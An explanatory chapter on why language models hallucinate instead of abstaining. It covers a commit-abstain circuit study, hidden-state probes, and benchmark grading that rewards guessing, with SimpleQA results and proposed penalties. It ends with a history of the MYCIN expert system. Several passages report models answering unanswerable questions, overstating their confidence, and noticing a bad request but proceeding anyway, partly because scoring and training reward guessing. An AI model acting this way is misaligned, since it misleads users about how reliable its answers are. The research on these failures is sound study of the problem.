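Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, argue that hallucination can be a failure of control, in which the model contains information that a question is unanswerable but answers anyway. They studied ten open-weight chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions in KUQ concern things like unsolved problems and future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the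 answer. MuSiQue questions require several documents, and the unanswerable ones are missing one.

The researchers measured each model's preference before it wrote anything, when every token in the vocabulary already has a raw score. They identified 17 tokens that open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and counted all other tokens as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is then

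Δ = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

For example, if "The" scores 12 and "Unfortunately" scores 9, the margin is +3 and the model leans towards answering. A negative margin means it leans towards abstaining. The sign of the margin matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and benchmarks. An AUROC of 0.81 means that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless signal. The margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

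### Finding the components

A model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each position separately. The outputs of these components add up, so the researchers could write the margin as a sum:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Here v₁ is the amount component 1 adds to the margin, and so on for all K components, while κ is the sum of the terms that don't come from any component. Positive amounts push the model towards answering and negative amounts towards abstaining.

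Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that matter by giving each of a model's 72 to 87 most promising components a gate, an adjustable number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They kept the model's own weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then trained the resulting gates further in two separate runs, one with added pressure to open every gate and the other with added pressure to close them.

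Gates on irrelevant components opened or closed in whichever direction the pressure pushed them. The researchers called a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. Together these components form the commit-abstain circuit, which made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

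The commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier. The first 70% of the layers contained, on average, about 2.5 of them for each abstention-promoting one, but the numbers were nearly equal across all the layers. On unanswerable questions, the running total of contributions rose towards answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. The total then fell sharply when the model abstained, but when it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through before falling. The researchers conclude that the model commits early and that a later correction is often too weak to reverse that commitment.

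The names of the components are somewhat misleading, however. The method sorts them by whether they add more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not by whether they push towards answering. In the researchers' example, a component that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstention-promoting, even though it pushes towards answering in both cases. Switching off the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more often, flipping 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also made the margin much worse at separating the two kinds of question, so these components seem to carry much of the information about answerability. The running total is therefore better evidence for a late correction than the positions of the named components.

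Making the correction stronger did not solve the problem, because it mostly made the models more likely to abstain whether or not a question was answerable. When the researchers amplified the abstention-promoting components up to threefold, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions on which they abstained rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

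### What the added policy improved

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to read the contributions of the circuit's components and decide whether the model should answer. The share of right decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, a gain of 12.2 percentage points. A similar network that read randomly chosen components outside the circuit did hardly better than the margin alone, so the choice of components mattered. Precision and recall figures in the paper make it possible to work out which errors the policy removed:

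| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions answered, before → after | Answerable questions declined, before → after | Right decisions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% | 71% → 92% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% | 67% → 75% |
| MuSiQue | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% | 70% → 77% |
| Average | 30% → 25% | 32% → 13% | 69% → 81% |

Most of the gain came from fewer abstentions on answerable questions. The models answered only slightly fewer unanswerable questions on average, but on MuSiQue they answered more than twice as many of these as before. The policy worked best on KUQ, where a question about the future or an unsolved problem may be easy to recognise by its type. Part of the gain may come from the threshold, which the researchers tuned for the new policy but left at zero for the plain margin.

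Performance also improved by an average of 6.9 points on two benchmarks that the policy had not trained on. This average includes results from two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion weights.

### What detectors can read

A probe can detect wrong answers without a map of the circuit. It is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, trained on labelled examples to predict from the model's hidden states whether an answer is right.

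*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared such a probe with the confidence that models state in words. On trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 17.8 percentage points, while the probe's estimate differed by 1.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions on which the model was right only 6.6% of the time, the gaps were 66.1 and 7.5 points. The hidden states therefore support a better estimate than the model's stated confidence. But a probe can be well calibrated on hard questions by giving all of them a low score, even if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, the probe for another model, Ministral-3-8B, separated them with an AUROC of only 0.63.

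Probes can also succeed for uninteresting reasons, such as tracking how difficult the questions are. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to a prediction across different questions once the difficulty of each question was known. They still helped separate two answers to the same question. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a method that read only the text. The probe missed errors more often on problems beyond the model's ability than on problems the model nearly solved, so it was weaker where a warning would be most useful. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes can also fail on kinds of data they haven't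 trained on.

Semantic entropy needs no access to the inside of the model. The user asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" give an H of 0. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai give ln 3, or about 1.1, the highest possible value for three answers. Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that the method can detect some hallucinations, mainly arbitrary ones that change from one attempt to the next. Kossen and colleagues later trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from hidden states, which avoids most of the cost of repeated answers, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

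This approach can miss a mistake that the model repeats. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) makes this point about methods that compare repeated answers, and the repeated false names that Huang and colleagues found show that it matters in practice. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because ten identical unsupported answers and ten identical abstentions both give an entropy of zero. *BEACON* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports 0.60 on a different benchmark. Semantic entropy is more useful for catching unstable guesses than for deciding whether a question has an answer.

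### Does the model know that it does not know?

These results have led some researchers to suggest that models "know what they don't know". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea by separating two kinds of false answer. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model with no information about her may guess Portland. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it may wrongly answer Chicago, because its training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together.

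The researchers gave 12,293 factual prompts to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's predictions a lot, they counted the error as a false association, and otherwise as a guess. They then tested how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors for Llama.

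| Signal | Guesses | False associations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the final hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The detectors caught most guesses but were little or no better than chance at spotting false associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject and contain little information about whether the answer is true. Some of the similarity between false associations and correct answers follows from how the researchers sorted the errors, but they found the same similarity when they disrupted other parts of the model that they had not used in the sorting.

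False associations made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% among the most popular subjects, which users probably ask about most. They are also hard to remove by training. A model trained to abstain on guesses did so on 82% of new guesses, while one trained to abstain on false associations did so on only 33% of new ones.

A model often contains a usable signal that a name is unfamiliar, and sometimes that signal controls whether it answers. But that doesn't mean the model contains a warning whenever it is about to hallucinate. In the Karpathy case, the name really was familiar, so the signal favored answering, and that part of the circuit contained no warning for the model to act on.

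The argument by Nguyen and colleagues has a similar gap. They show that an AUROC above 0.5 means the hidden states must contain some information about answerability across the questions as a group, but that information could still be missing on the questions a model gets wrong. Their policy is a rough test of this. If models failed mainly because they didn't act on information they had, a network reading the circuit should have prevented many of the failures. It prevented many on KUQ but few on SQuAD 2.0. A stricter threshold would have prevented more, but it would also have caused more abstentions on answerable questions.

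A probe's success doesn't prove that the model itself can use the information. The probe is trained on many labelled answers, and *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that it may have learned the task from them rather than uncovered a judgement already in the model. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction a probe uses to predict accuracy is nearly unrelated to the direction behind the model's stated confidence.

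Some behavioural evidence suggests that models can notice a problem without acting on it. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models impossible coding requests. In the three models that hallucinated least, 29% of hallucinations included a warning that something was wrong before the model went ahead anyway, compared with 4% in the two oldest models. The researchers suggest that models learn to notice a bad request before they learn to refuse it. However, the trend across all 17 models was fairly weak (a correlation of −0.46, with p = 0.06), and comparing different models can't show how any one of them developed.

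Better control could turn a false birthday into "I don't know", but it would not fill the gaps in knowledge behind the singleton bound.

It is also unclear how far the commit-abstain results apply to current commercial systems, which are much larger than the models in the study and can often search the web. The test questions are artificial too. One question the benchmark labels unanswerable asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement could, which may well be true. Another asks which party had many key figures returned to parliament, although the passage says that many of Labour's were not. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return, which is close to what the passage says. Both replies count as failures to abstain, but neither is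 a clear hallucination.

The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as most of the birthday errors. Adam Kalai's birthday has a correct answer, so this scoring would count a made-up date as a correct decision to answer and "I don't know" as a mistake.

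## A factual quiz: how scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model that guesses when it is unsure will therefore tend to outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why hallucination survives post-training. They illustrate the problem with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI researchers published in 2024. One question is in which years Santa Anna was vice president. Another language model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

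### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues published SimpleQA results for two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They later repeated the comparison for *Nature*, once with only the questions and once with an added instruction never to abstain.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 results | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
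| 2025 results | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Rerun, bare questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, bare questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun, told never to abstain | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Rerun, told never to abstain | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With bare questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini both times, although it makes about three to four times as many errors. In the rerun, subtracting only a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

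The last two rows show that GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge. When it had to guess, its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and overtook o4-mini's, but its error rate rose by 55.9 points. Only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it could abstain, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

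These figures illustrate how models behaved in 2025. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the same questions correctly.

### Why guessing is never worse

Under right-or-wrong grading, the penalty for an error is zero, so the correctness threshold is zero too. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response to a question with a finite list of plausible answers. An abstention always scores 0. If at least one answer on the list is right, the answers' chances of being right add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance above zero and therefore a positive expected score. If every answer is wrong, a guess scores 0, the same as an abstention.

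Even a tiny gain from guessing can decide a ranking. A model that guesses on 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know will give about 3 correct answers and 997 false ones, which adds 0.3 percentage points to its accuracy on those questions. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing gets about 25% right.

Faulty grading can add to the incentive to guess. Many benchmarks use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions to mathematical problems. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Gema and colleagues (2025) found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. When the key is wrong, a model that repeats its mistake scores higher than one that declines to answer, because the grader marks the mistaken answer correct. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, incorrectly writes that the two models score the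 same.

### How many benchmarks give credit for abstaining

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

The exception was WildBench, which uses real conversations and a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a reply containing hallucinations.

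The survey is small and covers only headline scores. One of the leaderboards, Stanford's HELM, belongs to a much larger collection that includes some tests where "I don't know" is the correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, though accuracy is its main score. Ravikumar found that four older benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) also give no credit for abstaining.

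### From scores to models

A benchmark can change a model directly if developers also use its questions for training. Each correct answer then earns a reward, an abstention earns nothing, and training shifts the weights towards always answering. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2026), who trained models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards the models more often tried to use software tools they didn't have, even though the training had involved no tools. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, but that figure comes from only two pairs of models.

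Benchmarks can also influence models that were never trained on them, because developers use scores to choose between versions of a model and between training methods. A version that abstains more will tend not to be chosen. This part of the argument is plausible but has less direct evidence. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers don't select on accuracy alone.

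### What post-training does to calibration

The finding that GPT-4 lost calibration after reinforcement learning dates from 2023, and newer tests on open models show the same pattern. Huang and colleagues, who counted the rise in confident errors, also found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 1.7 to 26.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 1.8 to 26.2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

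They attribute most of the surge to changes in the models' weights rather than to the chat format that post-trained models normally use, but their counts don't really support this. When they gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, the increase in confident errors shrank by about half in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. Even with plain prompts, the post-trained models' changed weights still led to 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as in the base models.

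Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tracked four open models through successive stages of post-training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was on average 9.3 percentage points higher after training on preferences than after the earlier training on example conversations, while accuracy hardly changed. Moon corrected most of this by rescaling each model's probabilities with a single fitted temperature, after which the two stages were about equally well calibrated.

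These results show that post-training can make a model overconfident, but not that accuracy benchmarks are the cause. Preference training can be done without an answer key, so it could make models overconfident even if every benchmark gave credit for abstaining.

### Stating the rule in the question

India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have discouraged guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers, and the instructions include the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models. In their "open-rubric" questions, the prompt states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. The researchers want developers to add such statements to the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many scores that reward guessing.

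To see how this would change developers' incentives, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA in February 2026. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it outputs the first answer, and otherwise it outputs "I don't know". The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all with default settings. (The code's README, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5.)

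The researchers first gave the models only the questions, and scored the answers using several different penalties for errors. They then repeated the test with the scoring rule in the prompt. For a penalty of 3, for example, they told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and that an abstention would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer. This gives the same incentive as scoring a correct answer as 1, an abstention as 0, and an error as -3. The table uses the penalty version, so the scores at a penalty of 0 are accuracies.

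| Model | Safeguard | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
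| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy by between 3 and 13 percentage points. But it also lowered the error rate, from 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Claude. These rates can be calculated by subtracting the second column of scores from the first, because at a penalty of 1 the score is accuracy minus the error rate. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the four models.

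When the rule was stated, the safeguard raised every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of 0, the prompt forbids abstaining, so the model instead picks the better of its two answers. This makes the gain there less impressive than it looks.

The table also shows that the safeguard helps when errors are penalized, even if the penalty isn't in the prompt. At an unstated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule lets the same system guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they do, so a cautious model no longer has to have lower accuracy. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when prompted to guess.

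All four models were overconfident at the higher penalties. Without the safeguard, each had a negative score at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt stated the scoring rule, and would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

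### Do models follow the stated rule?

Smaller models may not follow the rule at all. Moon gave 1,000 questions from two other factual quizzes to twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights each. At a stated penalty of 3, all twelve scored worse than a model that always abstains would.

On half of those questions, Moon also added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". At a penalty of 3, this raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line included, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention as the penalty rises. An evaluator who saw only the rise to 91% might conclude that the models were taking the penalty for errors into account, when they were mainly responding to the wording.

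Poor confidence estimates are only part of the problem. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models' choices still barely depended on the stated penalty.

A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked the models whether their answers were true, converted their replies into probabilities using questions with known answers, and let an answer through only if its probability exceeded the threshold. At a penalty of 1, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, scoring better than the "I abstain" line. But the conversion didn't always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one quiz, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the score at a penalty of 3 was worse than always abstaining.

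The models in this study were much smaller than the four in the *Nature* experiment, which did respond to the penalty. Still, the results are a reason to check whether models abstain more often as the stated penalty rises, and on which questions.

### Objections and replies

People who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. A test that states a threshold therefore doesn't measure how a model behaves in ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer from retrieved documents, subtracts 4 points for each wrong answer but doesn't tell the systems about the penalty. Answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. This approach measures the behaviour that customers get, but someone has to choose the penalty, and a system designed for lower stakes will lose points for behaviour that suits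 its users. Kalai and colleagues reply that stating the penalty makes the scoring fair even if the number is arbitrary. Developers could reasonably use both kinds of test, since they measure different things.

The three grades are also crude. "Sometime in autumn" would be a true and fairly useful answer about Adam Kalai's birthday, but it is neither a full answer nor an abstention. A date one day off gets the same grade as a date six months off. Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false trichotomy" but defend it as better than a false dichotomy, because it allows for "I don't know". Even sorting replies into three groups is hard. In Moon's study, more than a third of the replies that the main grader counted as abstentions didn't say so in their first sentence. A simpler grader that checked only the first sentence found almost no abstentions in three of the four model families.

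The most serious objection concerns errors that a model makes with high confidence. If a model is 95% confident in a false answer, the penalty has to exceed 19 before abstaining has the higher expected score. Incentives to guess when unsure don't explain such errors, and better instructions remove few of them. Huang and colleagues tried five remedies that don't change the model's weights, including cautious prompts, self-correction and repeated sampling. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

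Penalties could still help indirectly. They lower the score of a model that is often confidently wrong, so developers who use penalised scores to choose between models have a reason to look for training methods that reduce such errors. One candidate is Huang and colleagues' version of preference training, which limits how far training can push the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. It reduced confident errors in Mistral-7B by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

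It is unclear how common such errors are in the largest models. The two-answer safeguard can catch an error only if the model's answers differ, and it removed about two thirds of the errors made by Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Many of their mistakes on SimpleQA were therefore guesses that changed when the question was asked again. The incentive account explains these guesses better than it explains a false name that the model gives every time.

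### Adoption in 2026

Some developers and evaluators now penalise errors. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. The AA-Omniscience index, discussed below, also subtracts points for errors. Cheng and colleagues maintain a factuality leaderboard that reports both models' accuracy and how often they hedge.

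These are mostly additions to the usual tests, whereas Kalai and colleagues want to change the tests themselves. In September 2026, Ravikumar wrote that the dominant benchmarks still gave no reward for abstaining, and proposed that they report abstention rates and calibration alongside accuracy.

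## MYCIN: when a rule-based expert system declined to answer, and when it did not

A language model abstains only if training, a prompt or an outside program makes it do so. An expert system, an older kind of artificial intelligence, can stop because its rules don't produce a conclusion. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, in the 1970s. It advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis (inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord) and recommended antibiotics.

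*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, describes the program as having two parts: a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. Two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, supplied most of the early medical knowledge, and Shortliffe, then a medical student, turned it into a working program. The team chose rules partly because Cohen and Axline could follow a chain of them and say where it went wrong.

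### From a goal back to a question

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives a typical rule: if an organism is Gram-positive (a result of a standard staining test), is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal and works back to the facts that would establish it. The top goal was to find out whether the patient had an organism that required treatment. Under one rule, organisms associated with significant disease require treatment, so the program next had to establish whether the organism was significant. Under another rule, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule gave the part of the body a sample came from, so the program prompted the physician for it.

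MYCIN prompted the physician for laboratory results and used its rules only if the physician didn't have them. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it applied its rules first. The physician could type UNKNOWN in reply to a question, or give several answers with a certainty for each. Typing WHY displayed the reason for the question.

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a 1978 session about a 34-year-old man with meningitis. When the program asked whether he had caught the infection in hospital, the physician typed WHY. MYCIN listed five conditions it had established, including that the infection was bacterial, and showed that the hospital question was the last condition of a rule about which bacteria to suspect. The physician then typed HOW to see which rules had established that the infection was bacterial. Scott, Clancey and colleagues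 explain in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that the program kept a record of every goal it pursued and whether each rule succeeded, and built its explanations from that record. When a chatbot explains its answer, it generates more text, which may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer.

In this session, MYCIN recommended treatment despite missing information. The physician answered UNKNOWN about the patient's blood glucose, two details of his blood count and one group of neurological signs, and the laboratory had seen no bacteria in his spinal fluid. MYCIN recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, a combination meant to cover four kinds of bacteria that it had identified as possible causes from clinical evidence alone. When the cause was uncertain, it could recommend treatment for several possible causes without choosing one or abstaining.

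### Certainty factors and the 0.2 cut-off

MYCIN gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). To calculate a rule's contribution, the program multiplied the lowest certainty among the rule's conditions by the rule's strength. For example, a rule with a strength of 0.8 and three conditions with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 contributes 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48.

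When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties X and Y, MYCIN combined them as

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

With X = 0.4 and Y = 0.3, this gives 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. The first rule falls 0.6 short of full certainty, and the second closes 30% of that gap. Reversing the order gives the same result, and no number of partly certain rules can raise the total above 1.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, explains that most of these numbers mix how likely something is with how much it matters, so the numbers are not probabilities. For example, the rule for burned patients gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often causes fatal infections and resists common antibiotics. Kalai and colleagues keep likelihood and importance separate by comparing the probability of being right with a correctness threshold set by the penalty for an error. In MYCIN,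 a physician who disagreed about how harmful it would be to miss *Pseudomonas* would have had to change the strength of the rule.

The program treated a value as known only if its certainty was above 0.2. Two rules that each contribute 0.1 give a certainty of 0.19, so the value stays unknown. A third such rule raises the certainty to 0.27, and the value becomes known. Shortliffe writes that the team chose 0.2 by experiment. Without a cut-off, very weak evidence would have made the program follow long chains of reasoning and ask the physician questions that could hardly affect the result.

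The cut-off caused an argument within the project. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, gave many of them strengths of 0.2 or less and relied on the formula to add them up. William Clancey objected in a 1976 message that evidence should not count as unknown. He described the cut-off this way: "Above that point I know something; below it I know nothing".

An early version of the arithmetic could also make the program wrongly withhold a conclusion. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion's score to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would be subtracted from it, leaving 0.199, just under the cut-off. From about 1977, a new formula divided that difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two numbers, which gives 0.199/0.2, or more than 0.99.

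The exact strengths of the rules had little effect on treatment. In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's strength to a coarser scale. When they allowed only 0, a third, two thirds and 1 for positive strengths, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases but the treatment changed in only one. A single antibiotic often covers several organisms, so a rough ranking was usually good enough. A language model deciding whether to answer a factual question has less room for error, because a wrong date is wrong however highly the model ranked it.

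### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. Five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a specialist in training, a resident and a medical student each recommended a treatment for every case after reading the same summaries that the researchers entered into MYCIN. The comparison also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

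Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten recommendations for each case. They did not know who had made each recommendation, or that a computer had made one of them. They could rate a recommendation as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

| Source of recommendation | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by at least five of eight specialists | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable cause |
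|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Stanford faculty (five people) | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 of 10 | 0 or 1 each |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Specialist in training | 48 (60%) | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, though it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The specialists often disagreed with one another, so even a perfect prescriber could not have got close to 100%. In the three cases where MYCIN's recommendation lacked majority approval, it had recommended penicillin alone, and many of the specialists wanted a second drug as well. The hospital's own physicians missed no treatable cause either, but they tended to prescribe more drugs. In six of their ten cases, they gave two or three antibiotics when one or none would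 have been enough.

This is good evidence that a few hundred rules could match specialists on difficult cases of meningitis. But every patient in the study had a disease that the rules covered, so the study could not show what MYCIN would do when a patient had some other disease.

### How MYCIN stopped

MYCIN could not begin reasoning if the physician's answer was outside its vocabulary. It first checked whether the answer was a synonym or a misspelling, and in the 1978 session it corrected "MAEL" to "MALE". If that failed, it displayed a message that the answer was not recognised, showed some examples and asked again. Legionnaires' disease was understood only after MYCIN was finished, and the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, notes that the program responded to new bacteria of this kind with "unrecognized response". A language model accepts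 any text and continues from it, as three chatbots did with PGGB.

MYCIN could also fail to find a value for a fact. It skipped any rule whose conditions were false or unknown, and if it skipped every rule about the fact and the physician couldn't supply the value either, it had no other way to produce one. A language model can always produce a next token, so it outputs "I don't know" only if it selects those words over other continuations. Claude 3.5 Haiku has learned "can't answer" features that serve the same purpose as MYCIN's empty result, but a familiar name can switch them off.

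MYCIN also treated a conclusion as unknown when the evidence for it scored 0.2 or lower. Developers can set a similar threshold for a language model, but they need a score that tracks whether the answer is right. After post-training, the model's own probabilities are often a poor guide to that.

Each time, MYCIN stopped because a word or rule was missing or a number was too small. It did not need to detect that the case was beyond its competence.

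### The cholera patient

McCarthy's best-known example is a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. Given this information, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that. Cholera kills mainly through the loss of water and salts, so the urgent treatment is to replace them.

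The way MYCIN chose drugs explains the mistake. According to Shortliffe, it had a rule for every kind of organism on its list, giving the drugs likely to work against that organism, and it used only the organism's identity to list possible drugs. It then checked for problems such as allergies. The cholera bacterium was on the list, so the program accepted the answer and had a rule to apply. It also assumed full certainty for any answer the physician didn't qualify, so the evidence was well above the cut-off. Nothing in this process represented dehydration as a danger to the patient, and McCarthy points out that MYCIN could not represent illness or death at all.

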